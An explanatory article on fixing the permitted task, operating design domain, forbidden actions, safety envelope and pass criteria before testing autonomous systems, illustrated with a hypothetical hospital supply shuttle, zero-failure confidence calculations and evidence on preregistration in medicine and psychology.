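# Freezing the operating domain, forbidden actions and safety envelope before testing an autonomous system

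## What is fixed before an autonomous system is tested?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, some drones, some medical devices, and software agents that write code or book travel. Before testing such a system, its developers can write down what job it may do, under what conditions, what it must never do, what physical limits it must stay within, and what results will count as a pass. A frozen specification is a dated, version-controlled document that records these decisions. The developers judge the test against it and agree not to change it once results start to come in.

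The practice comes from engineering and clinical research. Engineers work from a baseline, an agreed description of a product that they change only through a formal procedure. Vehicle engineers added the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as place, weather, time and traffic, for which they designed a system. Clinical researchers contributed registration, in which they publish a trial's main outcome before they have results so that readers can compare what they promised with what they reported. A confirmatory test checks a claim that was fixed in advance, while in an exploratory test developers are still looking for claims worth testing. Most early work on a new machine is exploratory, which is fine as long as nobody presents it as confirmatory.

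### The parts of the specification

In a hypothetical example, a driverless shuttle carries supplies around a hospital campus on a fixed 2 km route. It travels at no more than 20 km/h, by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain up to a stated rate. One remote supervisor watches it.

The permitted task is the job the system may do, including its start, end and limits. Here, the shuttle's job is to take supplies from the central store to the ward building and come back. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Its "hub-to-hub" category closely matches this job, covering vehicles that carry people or goods on a predefined route with fixed start and end points. If the shuttle detours to the laboratory or gives a nurse a lift, it has left its permitted task, even if it drives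 well.

The usual reference for the ODD is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of its examples is a truck that carries parts from a fenced-off sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daytime only and on named roads. The shuttle's ODD is its route at any hour, in dry weather or in rain up to the stated rate. Harder rain is outside the ODD because the developers did not design the shuttle for it, but nobody has done anything wrong when it falls.

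Such limits usually have a physical cause. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for developers of automated road vehicles, traces them to what the vehicle can perceive and what it can physically do. For example, cameras may work poorly in low, bright sun, and water and ice lengthen the vehicle's stopping distance. Rain affects the shuttle in both ways.

Under the SAE International definition, a brief change in conditions need not count as leaving the ODD, because the driving system itself determines when a change calls for a response. This is reasonable on the road, but in a test, a shuttle with a faulty rain sensor could leave its ODD without detecting it or logging anything unusual. The testers therefore need a rain gauge that is not part of the shuttle.

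A forbidden action is something the system must never do, worded so that an observer can tell whether it happened. Moving with a door open qualifies because a person at the kerb can see it, and anyone who compares the door switch with the wheel speed can detect it. It is forbidden both inside and outside the ODD. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, quotes a requirement from the draft of the United Nations' global rules for automated driving that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". This is a reasonable aim, but it works less well as a forbidden action because two observers can agree that a collision took place and still dispute what caused it.

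The safety envelope is the set of measurable limits, such as speed or distance, that the system must stay within. One is the shuttle's limit of 20 km/h. Another comes from the European Commission, which says that an automated vehicle bringing itself to a safe stop should aim to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s², except after a severe failure. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At that deceleration, the shuttle needs about 3.9 m to stop from 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) once the brakes act, and about 6.0 m from 25 km/h. Raising the speed limit by 5 km/h because of a late delivery would therefore lengthen the braking distance by more than half.

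The ODD could also include speed, as in SAE International's example of a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. For the shuttle, it is more useful to keep speed separate from the ODD, because the shuttle controls its speed but not the rain. Unlike a cloudburst, driving at 22 km/h is a fault in the shuttle.

The fallback is what the system does to reach a safer state when it fails or leaves its ODD. Stopping, the obvious fallback for a slow vehicle, can be a poor one. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes two incidents in San Francisco in 2022. In June, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. In September, another stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven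 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the workshop's participants concluded that stopping is not always the safest way to fail, and they noted that a blocked road can indirectly cause deaths by cutting off access to a hospital. The specification has to name the places where the shuttle may stop, because a fallback specified only as "stop" would allow it to block the ambulance entrance.

It also has to define the supervisor's role. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice while it drives itself, from remote driving, in which that person steers and brakes in real time. "Watched by one remote supervisor" could mean either, and the two would need quite different tests.

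The last item to fix is the pass criteria, the results that the developers agree to accept as success. For the shuttle they might be 300 completed runs, at least 100 of them at night and at least 100 in rain within the limit, with no forbidden action, no speed above 20 km/h and every fallback ending at a named stopping place. These figures are only an illustration, and in road transport the manufacturer generally chooses the real ones. The European Commission tells manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data and of how competent, careful drivers perform. The draft UN rules set no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety argument and later monitoring, according to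 a session report carried by GlobalAutoRegs. A company that sets its own criteria can also loosen them, and outsiders will find that hard to detect unless the criteria are dated.

The parts differ most visibly in how the testers score an event:

| Event during the test | Part concerned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle delivers to the laboratory instead of the wards | Permitted task | The run fails |
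| Rain rises above the stated rate halfway round | ODD | No fault yet; the shuttle must now notice and begin its fallback |
| The shuttle moves with a door open | Forbidden action | The test fails, whatever the weather |
| The shuttle reaches 22 km/h on a slope | Safety envelope | The test fails, even on an empty road |
| After a sensor fault, the shuttle stops across the ambulance entrance | Fallback | The test fails, although the shuttle did stop |
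| The testers end the trial after 260 clean runs | Pass criteria | No pass: the criteria required 300 |

### Safe for what, and under which conditions

Developers usually use test results as part of the evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is standard to specify both the use and the setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry from its safety guidance, uses the phrase "a given application in a given operating environment", and BSI's *Safety case* (2023), from the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, uses nearly the same words.

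Kelly (2003) writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that "context-free safety is impossible to argue." Almost anything is dangerous if people use it in the wrong way or the wrong place, and Kelly gives the example of a house brick. A safety case therefore needs a scope section that states what is included and excluded, and a system description that identifies the version under discussion.

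For the shuttle, the full claim would be that version 1.0 is acceptably safe for carrying supplies between these two points, on this route, at up to 20 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or in rain up to the stated rate, with one remote supervisor. Nearly every phrase comes from the frozen specification. Without "up to the stated rate", the claim would cover thunderstorms. If it had the supervisor watching four shuttles instead of one, it would describe an arrangement that nobody has tried. Old evidence may well be relevant to the new claim, but somebody has to argue that it is. Narrowing the conditions also produces a different claim, because a failure rate averaged over day and night can differ from the rate at night.

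The developers then break the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. According to Hawkins, once they have defined the limits, they must show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Ordinary runs of the shuttle supply evidence for the first of these but little for the other two. For those, the testers would need to compare the shuttle's rain readings with the independent gauge and deliberately cause some faults. Kelly found that people writing safety cases often neglect the argument connecting the evidence to the claims. They supply hundreds of pages of fault analysis without explaining what it proves.

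Developers must define exclusions with the same care. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, they may not assume orderly surroundings by default. An extract on GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of standards, describes a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire, with hoses on the ground, traffic signals out and injured people calling for rides. Developers must state explicitly if their safety case does not cover unstructured scenes like this. A hospital evacuation would be such a scene, so the shuttle's developers must either include evacuations in their claim or record that they are excluded.

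Regulators have recently made this form of argument central to their rules. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. According to Sidley, the draft also requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. The rules' legal force varies from country to country. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties of a draft companion regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of that date.

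### What "frozen" means in practice

Freezing is mostly clerical work. The specification gets a version number, a date and a named owner, one person who can approve changes and must answer for them. Everyone involved agrees to judge the test results only against that version.

Developers can show that they wrote a specification before testing by dating it and lodging it with someone else before the first run. In the European Commission's template for an approval application, the manufacturer describes the ODD, the acceptance criteria and the test results in a single file, but a complete file does not show which of these the manufacturer wrote first.

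Testers also need to identify the software version under test. The European Commission requires an identification number for the approved driving software, and each safety-relevant event in the vehicle's log must be traceable to the software version running at the time. The shuttle's testers would benefit from doing the same. If the developers install an update after run 180, the log should record the first 180 runs as tests of a different system.

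Suppose the shuttle twice rolls past its stopping point on a wet ramp during the trial. The developers could decide that the ramp was never part of the ODD, strike out those two runs and report no failures. This would be post hoc redefinition, which means changing part of the specification after seeing results and applying the change to those results. The rule of judging by the dated version is meant to prevent this. The developers can exclude the ramp in version 1.1 through change control, the procedure for altering a frozen specification or system and renewing the evidence. The two failures still count against version 1.0, and version 1.1 needs its own runs. Freezing in this sense is compatible with Hawkins's advice to keep reviewing and updating the ODD throughout a system's life.

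Freezing a specification fixes what a test checks, but it does not show that the specification covers the right conditions. If developers froze one that covered only dry Sunday mornings, the shuttle could pass an honest test and the hospital would still learn very little about a wet Monday night. The hospital cares about the target operating domain, the conditions the shuttle will actually meet on its campus, and these may include things that nobody thought to write into the ODD. Hawkins warns that when developers omit an important condition, they may never consider it during safety work. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, notes that a safety case is usually defined for a specific application in a specific environment, and asks who or what handles a departure from that environment and who prevents misuse.

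Developers have two main ways to improve the operating domain, forbidden actions and safety envelope before freezing them. One is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could contribute to harm. For example, it might identify a wet ramp as a hazard before a shuttle encounters it. The other is human factors review, which examines the design's assumptions about the people who use, supervise or meet the system, such as whether one supervisor can stay alert through a night of uneventful deliveries.

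## Why does fixing the scope first change what a test result proves?

Suppose the shuttle completes the 300 runs in the pass criteria above and nothing goes wrong. The hospital wants to know how often something will go wrong later. Zero failures in 300 runs lets it put an upper limit on the failure rate, but not conclude that the rate is zero. That limit holds only if the developers decided in advance which runs would count.

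### The zero-failure limit

A run fails if the shuttle breaks any part of its specification, for example by moving with a door open, exceeding 20 km/h or stopping in the wrong place. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For a shuttle with a 1% failure rate, the chance of passing 300 runs in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A shuttle with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all.

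The usual cut-off for "seldom" is 5%. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. People who monitor drug safety call the approximation the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

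After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the hospital will accept no more than 0.5%, or one failed run in 200, the shuttle needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.995) = 597.6 clean runs, rounded up to 598. That is feasible, since it amounts to about 1,200 km of driving at between walking and cycling speed. Ruling out higher rates of very rare failures takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to deaths on American roads, which occur at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

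Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. No more than one in twenty shuttles that fail in 0.5% of runs or more would pass the test. The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that this particular shuttle is good enough. The difference matters once somebody starts changing the test.

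### Dropping the rain

Suppose the developers run a longer trial of 700 runs, 70 of them in rain, and three runs fail, all in the rain. The upper limit on the failure rate is now about 1.1%, the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of three or fewer failures in 700 runs. This is above the 0.5% the hospital asked for, so the shuttle has failed the trial.

Somebody then proposes taking rain out of the ODD. This leaves 630 dry runs without a failure and an upper limit of 0.47%, so the shuttle appears to pass. The proposal has some merit, since rain is harder for the shuttle, the hospital could keep it indoors on wet days, and the 630 clean runs did take place. But if the failures had happened at night, the developers could have made the same case for excluding night operation.

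To see how much this freedom matters, suppose the 700 runs are split into ten separate conditions of 70 runs each. One is rain, and the others might include dry nights, low morning sun and the change of shift. Suppose also that the true failure rate is exactly 0.5% in each condition, so the shuttle should not pass in the whole domain or in any part of it.

With the scope fixed, it passes only if all 700 runs are clean. The chance of that is 0.995^700, or 3.0%. If the developers may drop any one condition after looking at the results, the shuttle also passes whenever all of its failures fall within a single condition. For a given condition, that requires two things:

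- the other 630 runs are clean, which has a probability of 0.995^630, or 4.25%;
- at least one of the condition's own 70 runs fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.995^70, or 29.6%.

Multiplying these gives 1.26%. There are ten conditions to choose from, so the total chance of passing is 3.0% + 10 × 1.26%, or about 15.6%. The test should wrongly pass such a shuttle at most 5% of the time, but it now does so about three times as often, even though nobody has falsified any readings.

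Most of the increase comes from trials with just one failure, because the developers can always drop the condition in which it occurred. Three failures in the same condition are more informative. If the failure rate were equal everywhere, this would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the developers have good reason to suspect the rain. But the trial only suggested that the shuttle is safe enough in dry weather, and did not test that idea at the 5% error rate.

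A longer trial makes the problem worse. With 1,000 runs, 100 in each condition, the developers could drop up to four conditions and still have 600 failure-free runs to report. The same shuttle, which should fail, would then pass about 65% of the time. With the scope fixed, it would pass 4% of the time, even though a trial of that length allows one failure.

### Two honest routes to a dry-weather claim

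The simplest remedy is to write "dry weather only" into a new version of the specification and run the shuttle again. If it completes 598 new dry runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is just under 0.5%, and the 95% confidence level is valid. The 630 old runs do not count towards the 598 because the developers used those results to choose the claim.

Even a good shuttle could easily fail this test. One that fails in only 0.1% of runs, five times better than the hospital requires, has a 55% chance of completing 598 clean runs. Developers who find this too strict can instead plan 947 runs and allow one failure. That plan carries the same 5% risk of a false pass, but the good shuttle would pass about 76% of the time. The developers have to choose this plan before testing starts and report every attempt. A shuttle with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing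 each fresh test. If its developers made ten attempts without reporting the failures, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once.

Alternatively, the developers can decide before the trial which exclusions might be necessary. They could name ten candidate domains, such as "everything except rain" and "everything except dry nights", and reserve the right to claim any that succeed. Because this gives them ten chances to be wrong, they divide the permitted 5% error by ten, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The zero-failure formula also works at stricter levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for small medical trials. Each domain must now meet a level of 0.5%, which requires 1,058 clean runs (ln(0.005)/ln(0.995), rounded up) in each domain the developers want to claim.

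The total number of runs needed depends on how much the candidates overlap. If each leaves out only one of the ten conditions, most runs count towards nine candidates at once, and a trial of 1,180 runs would be enough for all ten. If the candidates have nothing in common, the developers need 10,580 runs. In either case, keeping the choice of candidate open requires extra driving, which the developers who dropped rain afterwards did not do.

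Software engineers similarly distinguish exploring from confirming. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, separate debug testing, in which engineers look for defects to fix, from acceptance testing, in which they assess the system as it stands. Debug testers usually look for conditions likely to cause failures, so the proportion of their tests that fail is a poor guide to ordinary use. Fixing the defects they find may not make the system much more reliable either. In one study of large IBM systems, more than 60% of the faults were of a kind that would cause a failure once in 5,000 years of operation. The 700-run trial was a good debug test for rain and became misleading only when the developers presented it as an acceptance test for dry weather.

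Bayesian statisticians have a way to use the 630 clean runs instead of ignoring them. They begin with a stated degree of belief, called a prior, and update it with the test results. Zhao, Robu and colleagues developed a cautious version, in which the assessor states only a partial belief and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior that fits it. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, to claim that it was at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need 476 million.

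The same formula works for the shuttle. Suppose the developers were aiming for a failure rate of 0.05%, ten times better than the hospital requires. To be 95% confident that the shuttle meets the hospital's 0.5% limit, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the developers hit their target needs 166 clean runs, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 1,140. The old dry runs could reasonably raise an assessor's starting confidence and shorten the next test. However, the assessor has to put a number on that confidence before the new runs begin, so that it can't be adjusted afterwards, and should allow for the developers having picked dry weather because of its clean record.

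### What the calculation assumes

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, lists the conditions behind the zero-failure limit. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) summarise them in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*: the mix of test cases must match the mix in real use, the runs must be independent, the testers must detect every failure, and there must be more than 100 runs and no failures. The system must also stay the same throughout. If any of these conditions does not hold, the limit can rise substantially. The table starts from 700 shuttle runs without a failure.

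| What happens during or after the trial | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 0.43% |
| The developers update the software after run 180, so only 520 runs concern the new version | 0.57% |
| The observers notice only half of the failures | 0.85% |
| Rain accounts for 10% of the test runs but 30% of real deliveries | 1.3% |
| The shuttle makes ten runs a day, and all ten succeed or fail together | 4.2% |

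Only the first of these meets the hospital's requirement.

The row about rain shows why a list of permitted conditions is not enough. After seventy clean runs in rain, the upper limit on the failure rate in rain is still 4.2%. If rain accounts for 30% of deliveries, it could add 1.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Bishop and Povyakalo give a more extreme case, in which a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five types of demand, but only six of the tests are of the rarest type. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.1%, but it rises to 4.0% if the rarest type makes up about 10% of real use instead of 0.2%. Adding 300 tests of that type beforehand would have kept the limit to about 0.22%.

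Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the missing information an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each situation in real use. An ODD lists the situations without their frequencies. The shuttle's frozen specification should therefore state the planned share of wet runs as well as the maximum rate of rain. Otherwise, the developers could technically meet the specification by testing through a dry summer and a few drizzly afternoons.

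Independence is harder to arrange for a vehicle than for some other machines. A reactor protection system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions become unsafe, normally resets after each shutdown, so its software always starts from the same state. The shuttle, by contrast, may meet the same badly parked van ten times in a day. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, suggest that testers could count a single trip as the unit, assuming each trip has the same chance of a mishap. They also say that vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as a truck in an open-face mine, are easier to assess than cars in general traffic, and the shuttle is closer to the truck. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how assessors can account for any remaining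 doubts about independence when they calculate the limit.

Changing the system may be the most awkward problem, since development is meant to improve it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note that if a car caused a death during testing, the company would have to redesign it, and the redesign could make the earlier data obsolete. The nuclear industry requires engineers who observe a failure to correct the software and retest it from scratch. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B power station in England to support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand.

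Real tests of autonomous vehicles rarely satisfy all of these conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) accepts that RAND's calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A further message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends such calculations as a check on optimism. A claim that lacks support even when every mile counts in its favour will also lack support under realistic conditions.

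### How advance registration has worked in medicine and psychology

The calculations above show how much people could gain from being free to redefine a test, but not whether they use that freedom or whether writing down a plan stops them. Medicine and psychology have evidence on both questions because many researchers in those fields now preregister their studies, which means registering their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in advance.

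*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

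Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, nearly half of these trials might have been published as successes, much as in the earlier period. Choosing the outcome afterwards is the medical version of dropping the rain. This comparison is better evidence than the headline one because it applies two different rules to the same trials.

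Because registration was introduced for every trial at the same time, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop in the headline comparison. Kaplan and Irvin tested some alternatives and found, for example, that the later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

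Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each report with the outcomes specified before the trial began. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed a correction. The reports gave 76% of the planned main outcomes correctly and included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

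Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers disclosed the change. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. Editors at one journal replied that advance specification was "not an altar at which to worship", but a sentence disclosing the change would have satisfied the project's rule. Another journal's editors said that readers could make the comparison themselves, though it took the project's trained reviewers between one and seven hours per trial.

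The closest case to autonomous systems comes from experiments on language models. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether these models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from strongly negative to above 1.0. A researcher could pick a defensible version and report that language models anchor as people do, do not anchor at all, or do the reverse.

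Not all of this spread is noise. Nine models may really behave differently, and so may one model on five different questions. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. The exercise does show how many reasonable-looking choices a tester has, and running another version takes only seconds and costs pennies. Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless when experiments are this cheap. Vaccaro replies that the cost of recruiting human participants used to limit how widely researchers could search, and that they now need another limit to replace it.

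Vaccaro's proposed template would suit the tester of a software agent fairly well. Under it, researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on computing time and retries, the rules for excluding responses, and which analyses are confirmatory. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried, because someone could otherwise search widely and then register only the version that worked. If they expect to adapt the experiment partway through, they write down the rule for doing so in advance. AI conferences require none of this, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) in *Reproducibility*.

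### Vague plans and unfair comparisons

Sceptics of preregistration have good evidence that many plans are vague and that researchers often depart from them. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. They set aside seven plans that lacked basic details such as a sample size or an analysis. Of the 27 studies they could check, 25 departed from the plan, and 24 contained at least one change that was not fully disclosed. Some changes were trivial. One team disclosed that it had mistakenly tested 81 children instead of 80. But in 12 studies the researchers had changed their rules for excluding data without fully saying so, and a change like that could remove the shuttle's wet runs from the results.

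Fear may be part of the reason. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage their credibility. About 17% of those who had preregistered said they had run into this problem. Late registration is another weakness. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a review of trials in journals on digestive and liver disease, a fifth of the registered trials were registered retrospectively.

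These findings count against treating a registration number as proof of anything. They are a weaker argument against preregistration itself, because Claesen and colleagues could find the undisclosed changes only by having a dated plan to check against, which a study that wasn't preregistered may not have.

The benefit of registration is harder to measure, because researchers who register may differ from those who do not. Several teams have looked for fairer comparisons than Kaplan and Irvin's. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on related topics from the same year. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro wrongly cites this paper among the evidence that preregistration leads to more null results. In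 medicine, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* compared acupuncture trials and found significant results in 53% of the registered ones and 56% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Other comparisons favour registration. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared registered and unregistered trials within the same medical reviews, so that both kinds addressed the same question. The unregistered trials showed larger effects. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined research on psychic powers, a useful field because there may be no real effect to find. Researchers found support for 16% of their hypotheses in preregistered studies and 46.6% in the rest. If psychic powers do not exist, properly run tests at the 5% level should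 support about 5% of hypotheses, so even the preregistered studies may have had other flaws. Thirteen of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry had been discontinued or had not yet reported.

Wiseman and Watt suggest that the record is mixed because some registries enforce plans more strictly than others. Reviewers at the registry they studied asked for revisions to almost every plan, and they do not let researchers alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Most psychology registries accept whatever researchers send and rely on them to police themselves. The studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined came from registries of this kind. The explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by randomly assigning studies to the two kinds of registry.

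### How much of this applies to engineering

The calculations apply in full because they depend only on how many ways the testers could have defined success after seeing the results. They would hold even if registration had made no difference in medicine. The medical and psychological figures apply less directly. They show that trained people with respectable motives do redefine their tests, but not how often vehicle engineers do it.

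In some respects engineers have less room for interpretation than psychologists. A speed log gives a single reading, such as 22 km/h, whereas a psychologist can measure prejudice in a dozen ways. Engineers mostly have freedom in deciding which runs count. If the rain gauge reads slightly below the permitted maximum at the start of a run and slightly above it at the moment of failure, someone has to decide whether the shuttle was inside its ODD. The developers should write that rule before the trial, when they do not yet know which answer would help them. Engineers who test in simulation have even more freedom, because they can run another version almost as easily as Vaccaro could.

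Engineering also differs from drug testing in that narrowing the scope can prevent failures. A drug does not become safer when its maker reports a different outcome, but the hospital avoids real failures if it stops using the shuttle in the rain. Three failures in 70 wet runs are ample reason to do that from tomorrow, and it would be foolish to wait for statistically perfect evidence. Those results do not show that the shuttle is safe enough on dry days, however. To claim that, the developers have to restart their count of test runs from zero.

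## How is the permitted task and operating domain written down?

Restarting the count only works if everyone agrees which runs belong in it. "The shuttle delivers supplies around the campus in light rain" is too loose, because two testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether the shuttle finished the job, whether the rain was light, and whether the shuttle should have been operating.

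### Where the task begins and ends

Engineers have put far more work into describing operating conditions than into describing tasks. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which BSI published as PAS 1883, defines the driving task as steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, and excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations. A complete ODD could therefore allow the shuttle to drive past the laboratory without specifying whether it may deliver there, so the developers have to write the task down separately.

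A run could start when the shuttle is standing in the store bay with its doors closed and its self-check passed, and end when it is back in that bay with its brake on and its load signed for at the wards. During the run, the shuttle may choose its speed up to the limit, give way, wait and stop. It may not pick a destination, leave the route or start a run by itself. Store staff load it, ward staff unload it, and the supervisor releases each run and decides when the shuttle may set off again after a fallback.

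The log has to record each of these handovers. The specification should state, before testing begins, whether the shuttle still counts as having completed a run if the supervisor told it how to get past an obstacle such as a parked van.

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the engineering company HORIBA MIRA and its partners wrote for the UK Department for Transport, recommends two further lists. The first covers the behaviours the vehicle must be capable of, such as giving way at a crossing. The second, borrowed from aerospace, is a minimum equipment list of the parts that must be free of faults before the vehicle may operate in a given mode. If one sensor failed, the shuttle's list might still allow daylight runs at a lower speed. Without a list, the shuttle could set off with a failed sensor and still meet every written condition on roads and weather.

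### From attributes to values

Khastgir sorts operating conditions into three branches. Scenery covers fixed features, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions are weather, light, airborne particles and radio connections. Dynamic elements are things that move, including other traffic and the vehicle itself. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), kept these branches. PAS 1883 is now a guide to applying that standard, according to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025).

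Each branch divides into attributes, and developers specify the permitted values for each attribute. They can instead specify only a broad category, but this permits everything within it. Under ISO's rules, an ODD that allows rain without setting a limit also allows a cloudburst, and one that lists the hospital campus as a zone also includes the car park, unless the developers exclude it.

"Light rain" is better than "rain", but people can still define it differently. Khastgir suggests less than 2.5 mm/h for light rain, up to 7.6 mm/h for moderate and up to 50 mm/h for heavy, and lets developers choose other classes. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir also requires developers to state the period and area over which they average the rate.

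Whether a run was inside the ODD can depend on the period over which rainfall is averaged. Suppose it rains at 10 mm/h for two minutes and then stops. The ten-minute average is 2 mm/h, which is light rain, but the one-minute average while it is raining is 10 mm/h, four times the limit for light rain. Those two minutes are a third of the shuttle's six-minute run.

The instrument also has to suit the averaging period. A common rain gauge collects water in a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm of rain. In steady rain of 2.5 mm/h, it tips about once every five minutes, so one-minute readings would be either 0 or 12 mm/h. To use a one-minute average, the testers need something like a laser disdrometer, which counts and sizes individual drops.

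Published examples are often less careful. Khastgir reproduces the ODD of the Capri project, which held an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The ODD allows rain up to 10 mm/h and wind up to 15 m/s but gives no averaging period for either. Its checklist version allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the written-out version allows both without a depth limit.

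Here is a short ODD for the shuttle, with invented figures:

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted values | How the testers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Route | The surveyed 2 km route, with no detours | Position log, compared with the survey |
| Scenery | Surface | Asphalt, dry or wet; water up to 10 mm deep; no ice or snow | Depth gauge on the ramp; road temperature sensor |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Disdrometers at both ends of the route; the higher reading counts |
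| Environmental conditions | Light | Any level; "dark" means below 50 lux | Light meter on the roof, separate from the shuttle's controls |
| Environmental conditions | Wind | Up to 10 m/s averaged over ten minutes; gusts up to 15 m/s | Wind gauge on the store roof |
| Environmental conditions | Link to the supervisor | Delay below 0.3 seconds | Time stamps at both ends |
| Dynamic elements | People | Pedestrians, wheelchair users and cyclists; no more than ten within 20 m | Count from recorded video |

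The row on light replaces the phrase "by day and night". Khastgir defines day as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux, so the phrase, read literally, would leave out dusk, dawn and most lamp-lit paths.

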